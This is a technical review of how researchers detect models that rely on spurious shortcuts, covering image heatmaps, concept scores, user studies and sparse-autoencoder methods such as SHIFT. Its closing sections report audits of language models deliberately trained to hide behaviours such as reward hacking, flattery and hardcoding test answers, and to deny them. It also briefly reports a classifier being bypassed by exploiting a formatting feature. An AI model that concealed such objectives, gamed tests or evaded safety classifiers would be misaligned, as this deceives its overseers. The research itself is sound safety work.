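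The researchers also compared heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. On the skull-stripped scans, relevance concentrated at the boundary of the brain tissue. The most relevant areas for the original and black-and-white versions overlapped by 24% to 31%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. With the whole-head versions, the overlap was 10% or less. The team concluded that the networks relied mainly on volume and shape, including atrophy (the loss of brain tissue) and features introduced by skull-stripping.

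Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the position of the brain's surface is evidence of the disease, and a network that uses it has not learned a shortcut. But the software also affects where that surface appears in the scan, because it deletes everything outside its estimate of the brain and leaves a sharp step from tissue to black. A network might respond to this step, or to any tendency of the software to cut differently around shrunken brains. The heatmap would show a bright line in the same place under both explanations, so it can't distinguish them.

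The black-and-white scans don't separate the atrophy from the cut either, because the outline preserves both. The study also had to train new networks on these scans. They reached about 80% accuracy from shape alone, but this doesn't show that the network trained on grey levels ignored those levels. A more direct test would strip the same scans with different software, or move the cut by a few millimetres, and see whether the diagnoses change. The study reports no such test, and because all its scans came from ADNI, it can't support the heatmaps with a drop in accuracy on outside data. The case for a shortcut is therefore weaker than in the COVID-19 study.

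### Shortcuts in medical foundation models

PubMedCLIP is a foundation model, a model that developers reuse for many tasks. *RoentMod* (2025) tests such models, along with ordinary multi-task classifiers, by using an image generator to add one disease to a chest X-ray and checking whether the predictions for other diseases change. Those predictions changed in every model tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Of the two foundation models tested, ElixrB showed strong effects for every disease. Ark+ was less affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings. Some of these shifts may be reasonable because certain diseases occur together, and the generator may have changed more than intended.

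In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked inside the foundation model MedCLIP. They attached 17 probes (small linear classifiers) to successive layers of its image network and trained each to detect a disease from its layer's activations. Patterns consistent with scanner noise appeared in earlier layers, and patterns consistent with chest drains in later ones. The final probes ranked patients well, but their predicted probabilities were unreliable.

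A probe can find information in a layer that the diagnosis does not depend on. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this point about hospital identity. It cites an experiment on UNI, a model for tissue slides, in which a correction reduced the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579. The AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the disease information did not depend on recognising the hospital. The review also warns that such corrections can remove real medical information, because hospitals treat different patients.

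A model can contain a cue without using it, which also complicates the study of general-purpose vision transformers in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026). An attention head controls how much information flows from each patch of the image to another part of the network. One head in the researchers' model gave the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice the average weight of the centre in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they replaced the corner with texture from its surroundings, the head's weight on it fell in 158 of the 200.

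They then switched off the same head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Its diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspect heads changed the diagnosis for 9.8% and 11.7% of these groups, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, so the shortcut survives. But we would see the same result if the classifier made little use of the text. Painting out the text and recording the diagnosis would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers recorded only how the edit changed the head's attention.

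## A blind test: planted shortcuts that users were not told about

Published successes such as the copyright notice and the hospital markers can't show how often a display misses a shortcut, because researchers seldom write up a heatmap that revealed nothing. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to plant a shortcut and test the display with users who don't know about it.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a blind test of post hoc explanations, which are computed after a model has been trained. They imagined an engineer who receives a trained model for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They asked whether explanations would alert her.

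Earlier evidence conflicted. Researchers had used explanations to expose models' reliance on snow and copyright notices, but in several user studies people struggled to use explanations to find a model's faults. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the conflict to what the user knows beforehand. In their tests, explanations could often confirm that a model relied on a visible cue the user already suspected, but were much worse at revealing a cue that nobody had named.

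### Planting the cues and checking that they worked

The researchers used three cues and tied each one to a single category in the training data:

- a hospital tag reading "MGH"
- a pattern of paired vertical stripes
- a blurred background, which they class as a non-visible cue

They added these to three datasets. The first contains 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which the model sorts into five age groups from infancy to post-puberty. The tag appeared on the "pre-puberty" scans. The second contains 5,778 training X-rays of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and the third contains photographs of ten dog breeds. The models were a small network and the much larger ResNet-50. For each condition, the team trained five copies from different random starting points and averaged the results.

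A model trained on tagged scans might still ignore the tag, so the researchers measured its reliance with an intervention test. For a model f, a cue c and the category j that the cue accompanies, the spurious score is

SC(f) = P[ f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

where x + c is the image x with the cue added. In words, take the images without the cue that the model assigns to some other category, add the cue, and count how many switch to category j. For example, suppose the model assigns 160 untagged scans to categories other than "pre-puberty". If 144 of them become "pre-puberty" once they have the tag, the score is 144/160 = 0.9.

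A model counted as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every category. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a normal model might rely on some other cue in the data, since the score covers only the three they planted.

### The explanations under test

The team tested four types of heatmap: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but as it works back to the pixels, it discards any negative gradient at each unit that outputs only positive values. This produces sharp, clean-looking pictures.

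They also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method for scoring named concepts of the kind introduced at the start. A linear classifier separates the activations of images with and without the concept at one layer, and its weights form the concept direction v. For an image whose activations at that layer are h, the sensitivity of the score f_k for class k is

S(x) = ∇f_k(h) · v

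The sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move in the concept's direction. If the gradient of the class score is (2, −1) and the concept direction v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. If 45 of 50 "pre-puberty" scans have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9.

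For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six parts that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions, and each concept had 325 example images. The researchers trained each linear classifier 100 times and tested the scores for statistical significance, to avoid detecting a concept by chance.

Training-example ranking, the third kind of explanation, lists the training images that most affected a given prediction. The team computed it with influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss (its error) on a test image would change if one training image counted for more and the model were retrained. For a test image x_t and a training image x_i, the influence is

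I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves. Suppose a model has a single weight, the two gradients are 3 and 4, and H is 2. The influence is then −3 · 4 / 2 = −6. The negative sign means counting the training image more heavily in training would lower the loss on the test image.

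These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed the influences for the linear model instead. Its outputs correlated with the network's at 0.87.

### Detection, similarity and false alarms

The team defined three measures for heatmaps. Each compares two images using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

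- Known-cue detection compares the shortcut model's heatmap for an image with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' heatmaps for ordinary images without the cue. A high value is bad because the shortcut model looks normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for images with the cue. A high value is bad because a model that ignores the cue looks like one that relies on it.

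The values for the tag on the hand X-rays were:

| Heatmap | Known-cue detection | Similarity on ordinary images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

For plain gradients, 0.65 means that the shortcut model's heatmap was moderately close to a picture of the tag alone, which could support the suspicion of someone who already suspected the tag. But the normal model's heatmaps of the same tagged scans looked moderately similar (0.51), so that support is weaker than it seems.

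The 0.37 is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of ordinary scans do not reveal the tag, but on their own scale, 0.37 means the two models' maps had little in common. That difference isn't necessarily a warning, because the maps of two normal models with different starting weights might differ just as much. The paper doesn't report that comparison. The engineer also has only one model, so she can't see how its map differs from a normal one. Nothing in the map itself points to a tag, because ordinary scans don't contain one.

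Guided backpropagation had the best detection value, 0.81, but the worst values on the other two measures. The two models' heatmaps were very similar on ordinary scans (0.75) and nearly as similar on tagged scans (0.68). The method shows the tag clearly, but much of that clarity has little to do with whether the model uses the tag.

The researchers also compared the normal model's heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal map of the tag. This gives the fairest test of false alarms, because the known-cue measure uses the same ideal map:

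| Match with a map of the tag alone | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, shortcut model | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Plain gradient, normal model | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation, shortcut model | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation, normal model | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored the tag than for the model that relied on it. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a model is using the tag as a shortcut.

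Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. The blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. On the hand X-rays, known-cue detection fell to 0.21 for plain gradients and 0.13 for guided backpropagation. Another table in the paper's appendix gives the blur model a much higher match with the ground truth, 0.70 for plain gradients. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

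TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers scored only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the shortcut models and the normal ones. That doesn't prove there was no difference, but a user looking at those scores would have had no obvious reason for concern.

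A method called ACE tries to avoid having to name concepts by cutting images into segments and treating groups of segments as concepts. In a side experiment, the team checked whether ACE's segmentation step would isolate the planted cues. It separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

When the model relied on the tag, training-example ranking returned more tagged training scans for a tagged test scan. This helps only a user who picks a tagged scan and notices what the results share. A common quality check for rankings can be misleading here. It counts how many of the top training images belong to the same category as the test image, and the shortcut models scored better on it than the normal ones, probably because all the tagged training scans were "pre-puberty", so ranking by the tag also returns images from the right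 category.

### Heatmaps that ignore much of the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had already shown the weakness of guided backpropagation with two tests of whether a heatmap changes when it should.

The first test destroys what the model has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, until the whole network was random. A heatmap that explains the model should change completely as this happens. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did not, no matter how many layers were randomized.

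In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Plain gradients again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

When the researchers randomised the network's top layers, the signs of the pixel scores from integrated gradients became unrelated to the original ones, but the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird. A viewer who looked only at brightness might not notice that the network no longer worked.

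The researchers compared the unchanging heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. This could also explain some of the false alarms in the 2022 study, since a heatmap method that acts like an edge detector would highlight the sharp edges of a printed tag in any model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. In many photographs, the only object is also the one that determines the label, so heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The paper instead uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and compares models trained on different objects. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. Failing the 2018 test is therefore weaker evidence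 against a method than it first appeared. The 2018 test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image network and reports that the heatmaps change considerably when the weights do.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the randomisation with more methods and added other defects. Several methods hardly responded to changes in the upper layers, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps. A planted background was easier to detect. The team put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and the model trained on these pictures sorted images of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. They compared each heatmap with a map of the background weighted by the model's response to the background alone. All 15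 methods had similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.98. But the researchers already knew that the background was the shortcut, and it filled most of the picture.

### What users recommended

Similarity scores don't measure what a person would conclude from a display, so the 2022 study also tested 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

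The researchers randomly told some participants about possible spurious cues and left the rest uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, ranked training examples or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
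| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed users who saw no explanation gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4. With each of the three explanations, the median was significantly lower, at 3, the middle of the scale. Explanations lowered users' confidence but did not lead them to reject the model. Even among informed users, only those shown TCAV scores gave it a median rating below 3.

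Unlike the wolf experiment, this one also included a normal model. Without explanations, uninformed users rated the two models the same. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one. This is a modest move towards calibrated trust, so the paper's title is somewhat too bleak. Training examples lowered the ratings of both models, including the normal one's from 4 to 3, so users became warier of both and could not tell them apart.

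A warning without an explanation didn't help either. The informed users who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 and the normal model a 3. The reversal may be due to chance, because a median on a five-point scale can change by a whole point when a few people change their answers. But nothing suggested that knowing about possible cues was enough without a way to check for them.

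Informed users of TCAV rejected the model, which fits how the method works. TCAV gives each concept a name and a score, so a user who knows what to look for doesn't have to interpret a bright patch on a heatmap. But someone must first choose the right concept to test.

The 2020 paper included a smaller study that helps explain why people hesitated. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and all of them saw heatmaps. Their median ratings, on the same scale, were:

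| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the model that relied on the background, most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Even so, they rejected it less firmly than the model trained with wrong labels, which they judged almost entirely by its visibly wrong predictions, with little use of the heatmaps. Judging a model by its predictions is risky with shortcuts, because a model that has learned one usually gives the right answers on familiar images. Adebayo and colleagues add that people can easily check a dog's breed for themselves, and might depend more on the heatmaps in a field they don't know.

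### When the inspected images contain the cue

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the engineer sees only images without the cue. In practice, she would often inspect held-out images from the same source as the training data. Delzer and Bender note that these often contain the same spurious correlations. Anyone who looks at their heatmaps would then see images that contain the cue.

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL had the copyright notice. If someone picks ten of them at random, the chance that none has the notice is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 20 photographs, it is about 1%. If the engineer with the arthritis model took her test scans from the hospital that supplied the training scans, she would need only one scan of the affected grade to see the tag, since every scan of that grade would have it.

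This makes the blind condition look too pessimistic for common, visible cues. But the engineer still has to notice that the heatmap is bright over the tag, decide that the tag matters, and rule out a false alarm, which the normal models' heatmaps show is a real possibility. She would fail to notice blur, because the heatmaps barely indicated it even on blurred images. And if the test scans come from a new hospital that doesn't use the tag, she is in the situation that the researchers simulated.

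They therefore advise users who are checking a visible cue with a heatmap to choose images that contain the cue and to explain the score of the category it accompanies. A heatmap for a different category may not highlight the cue. SpRAy requires less work from the user because it sorts heatmaps without needing a named cue.

### Letting another program read the explanations

People might fail to find a shortcut because the explanation contains no sign of it, or because they can't recognise the sign. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to distinguish these two causes by replacing the human reader with a classifier.

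For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a second classifier to predict from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. They trained it on explanations from 70 models of each kind and scored its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models. Guessing would score 0.5.

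| Explanation | Flat shapes: square / stripe / noise | 3D scenes: square / stripe / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Training examples | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.57 |

For the 3D scenes, the heatmaps identified the shortcut models almost perfectly, even when the images lacked the cue and came from categories it had never accompanied. The researchers saw nothing in the heatmaps for these images that a person might use to identify the models, but they did not test this with participants.

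So the explanations contained far more information than the 2022 user study suggests, but an engineer with one suspicious model can't easily use that information. The classifier had learned from 140 models, half of which had the cue it was meant to detect. A detector for unknown shortcuts would have to recognise cues that were missing from its training, and the experiment did not test that.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. In a toy example, they compared ideal heatmaps, which highlighted only the stripe, with heatmaps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.00 on the known-cue measure and the noise scored 0.97. On their own measure, the ideal maps scored 0.82 and the noise 0.51. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images score close to zero on the known-cue measure, so it seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the maps. The differences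 between models in the 2022 study therefore deserve more weight than the absolute values.

More recent work tries to produce an explanation that names the cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that uses an audio-language model to help find sounds that recur in an audio classifier's explanations. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four. For the other, it reported a continuous sound when the planted cue was wind. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. Four shortcuts are too few to establish a reliable detection rate, but a description such as "wind" would spare users from having to interpret a highlighted patch.

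*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) extends the ranking of training examples. The researchers add a coloured patch to some of the dog pictures in the training set, varying the proportion from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. They then add the patch to pictures of ships and check whether the method locates it. Varying the proportion is useful because it can show how common a cue must be before a model depends on it and an explanation reveals it. But the researchers choose ship pictures that contain the patch, so the test concerns a cue they already know about.

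No one seems to have published a repeat of the 200-person study using these newer methods. The nearest equivalents are blind audits of language models, in which investigators search for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is.

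## Language models: finding and removing an unwanted cue among internal features

A language model converts each token of a text (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations. Developers can build a text classifier by training a simple linear model on those activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built one to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well using gender or profession.

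The team then tried to remove the gender cue by switching off internal features, a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They did this without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

As in image networks, a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a person can't tell whether a classifier ought to use it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features, most of which are inactive on any given token. For a list of activations x, it gives

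x = Σ f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x.

The autoencoder learns its features from ordinary text, without labels, by minimising

‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the size of the error in the reconstruction x̂. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature activations multiplied by λ (0.1 in this study), which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Suppose the model's activations are (3, 4). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct them exactly with feature activations of 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 0.1 · 7 = 0.7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5 also reconstructs them exactly,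 but the penalty is only 0.1 · 5 = 0.5. Training therefore tends to give a common pattern its own feature.

Researchers hope each feature will have one recognisable meaning, but the loss does not require this. The remainder ε(x) also accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a person can't interpret any part of a cue that ends up in the remainder.

### Ranking the features

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To find the features that mattered to the classifier, they estimated how much its loss m on the training biographies would change if they set a feature's activation a to zero. The exact answer takes a separate run for every feature. A linear approximation covers all of them at once:

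change in m ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (0 − a)

This approximation can fail where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss is m = (2 − a)² and the feature's activation is a = 2. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but switching the feature off would raise the loss from 0 to 4. The team found that the approximation underestimated some effects in the early layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between a and zero, as integrated gradients does for pixels. In this example, the average gradient is −2, and the estimate becomes −2 · (0 − 2) = 4, the correct value.

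Sixty-seven features had a large enough effect to keep. Gender and profession both predict the label perfectly in the training data, so the ranking could not separate them and the researchers had to do it themselves.

### Reading a feature from text

For each of the 67 features, the researchers looked at the passages where it was most active, taken from a large general text collection, with the active words shaded. They also checked which words the language model became more or less likely to produce when they switched the feature off. They removed one feature because it was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", but kept another because it was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

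The same procedure would not have worked with neurons, because neurons are much harder to interpret. The team asked machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, against 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. A common mistake among raters was to name a topic, such as politics, when the feature was responding to grammar, such as plural nouns.

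Researchers can also misinterpret what a feature represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that researchers had labelled "reasoning" because they were more active on texts containing reasoning, and found that many were better explained as responses to typical wording. If a behaviour nearly always comes with a stock phrase, an autoencoder can easily represent the phrase and miss the rest of the behaviour. Someone interpreting the feature can then mistake the phrase for the behaviour, much as a classifier can use snow to identify wolves.

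Newer tools make such mistakes easier to catch. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lets a user type in a new text and see whether it activates a feature. For each feature, the tool also tabulates the classifier's predicted topics against the true ones, using only texts that activate the feature, so the user can check whether the classifier makes a particular error when the feature is active.

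### What switching the features off achieved

Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They measured how often its answers matched each person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender. A 50% match with gender means the answers are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
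|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender, and SHIFT removed most of its reliance on that cue. Retraining the linear classifier on the same biased biographies then further improved its accuracy on profession, since it had few gender features left to use.

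The concept bottleneck is another method that needs no balanced data. Its classifier receives only a biography's similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so the developer has to specify the relevant concepts in advance. In the next two comparisons, the researchers chose what to remove using gender labels from the balanced set, an advantage SHIFT did not have. Removing neurons still did much worse than SHIFT. Removing features matched SHIFT's overall accuracy on profession but was less accurate on the worst-performing group, so the human judgements used in SHIFT were at least as good as selection based on the labels.

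The researchers who judged the features had created the link with gender themselves, so the experiment shows that people can recognise and remove a known cue among internal features, but not how often they would notice one they weren't expecting. Adebayo and colleagues' blind test on images found a large gap in performance between those two tasks.

### Deleting the words instead

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task, which uses the Bias in Bios collection of biographies, was too easy to show the value of sparse autoencoders. Its main experiment deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data and trains a new linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M. This classifier identified the profession correctly 93.7% of the time on balanced data and 89.2% in the worst group, about as well as SHIFT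 with retraining. Accuracy was lower, at 86.5%, with the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

The post also reports results for SHIFT with only some of the features switched off. Ten of the 55 come from the embedding, the model's first step, which represents each token separately. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from features that do little more than detect words like "she".

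Deleting words takes less work, but the developer has to know which words to delete. SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue the developer didn't expect, which word deletion can't do. The post recommends harder tests, such as separating correct answers from flattering ones in a reward model, where no short list of words defines the cue. It does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

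Researchers have also automated SHIFT to compare autoencoders with each other. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, scores the result as

(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after a program has switched features off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. In the original SHIFT experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

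The automated score is a poor guide. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four autoencoders and computed the score at many points during training. When the ten most relevant features were switched off, a standard setting, the score fell during training for two of the four, as if training had made them worse. In a simulation where the true features were known, the score was negatively correlated with autoencoder quality when many features were switched off.

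The 2024 study found that the score rose on average during training, mostly in the first 20 million tokens. Chanin trained for 1.5 billion tokens, so both results may be right. Neither study tested a human judge. The benchmark's problems mean that a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder will isolate an unwanted cue, but they don't undermine the original SHIFT result.

### Comparison with simpler methods

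In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders improve the probes that researchers train on a model's activations. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. They then compared probes that used autoencoder features as input with baselines that applied five standard methods, including logistic regression, to the raw activations.

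To make the comparison fair, the researchers asked whether adding autoencoder probes would help a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best for each task. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would fall slightly. Adding the probes also gave no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unequal. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, the probes did worse than logistic regression.

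The autoencoder probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, which is where a shortcut would do the most harm. The researchers first suspected that the probes relied on spurious features, so they had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. On two tasks, this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the original drop. One case had a simpler cause, which was that a feature for the phrase "living room" was not active on the French phrase at all, so its score fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after translation into French.

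Kantamneni and colleagues also used internal features to look for flaws in the datasets, and at first the features seemed valuable. When the task was to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text, a single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to check the dataset, where they found a real artefact, with AI texts more often ending in a full stop and human texts in a space.

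The researchers then looked for the cue without the autoencoder. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so a researcher could have reached the same conclusion without the autoencoder. The result was similar for a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An autoencoder feature for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also pointed to the mislabelled sentences.

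This is a strong argument against claims that sparse autoencoders are necessary, but a weaker one against using them. The researchers found the full-stop cue with the autoencoder first, so they knew what to look for when they tried the baseline. They also note that an ordinary probe gives one direction, while an autoencoder can separate several cues of different importance. If a classifier relied on both punctuation and topic, the autoencoder's list of features might reveal both.

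According to *AudioSAE* (2026), Bricken and colleagues trained a linear classifier on autoencoder features to recognise prompts related to biological weapons. They found that it treated a feature for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, and they used this feature to get harmful prompts past the classifier. Switching the feature off lowered the classifier's performance.

### Blind audits of language models

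An auditor looking for a language model's hidden behaviour faces much the same problem as the engineer with the arthritis model, because neither knows what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training, to score well without giving better answers. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this aim, then asked four teams who had not been told about it to investigate. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

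Three successes show that a blind audit can work, but they don't show how much internal features contributed. To measure that, researchers need to repeat the search with and without each tool, which people can't do once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator.

The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing regulation of AI. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model in every condition and had one additional tool in most of them. The investigator then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

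When the agent could only talk to the audited model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internal features. In this tool, a second language model wrote many text openings, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model in the collection.

Autoencoder features did help in one case, a group of models biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the features. They concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it found the bias. But another tool that reads internal activations succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15.

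In other cases, the right feature appeared but the agent failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Cardozo and colleagues' heatmaps likewise contained information that the researchers could not see in them.

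These results may not apply to every investigator or model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools. They planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer internal traces than gradual development would. If so, internal features would be even less useful for investigating a more realistic model.

### Looking for the cue in the data first

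*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts instead with the training texts. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning, and measures how the classifier's probability for the associated label changes.

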